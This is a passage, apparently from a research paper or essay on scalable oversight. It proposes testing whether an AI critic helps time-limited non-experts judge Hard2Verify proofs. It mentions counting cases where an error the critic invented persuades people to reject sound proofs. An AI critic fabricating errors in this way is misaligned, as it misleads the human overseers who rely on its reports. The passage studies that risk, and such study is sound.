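Experts with plenty of time can supply the missing labels. The annotators of Hard2Verify spent about two and a half hours on each solution and had the official solutions to help them. An experiment could give the same solutions to people with only fifteen minutes and no official solution, let half of them use a critic, and compare both groups' verdicts with the experts' labels. This would measure whether the critic helped people judge work more accurately when they could not properly check it themselves. The experiment would also count the cases in which an error the critic invented persuaded someone to reject a sound proof. Applying the result to work that experts cannot check either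 would still be an extrapolation.
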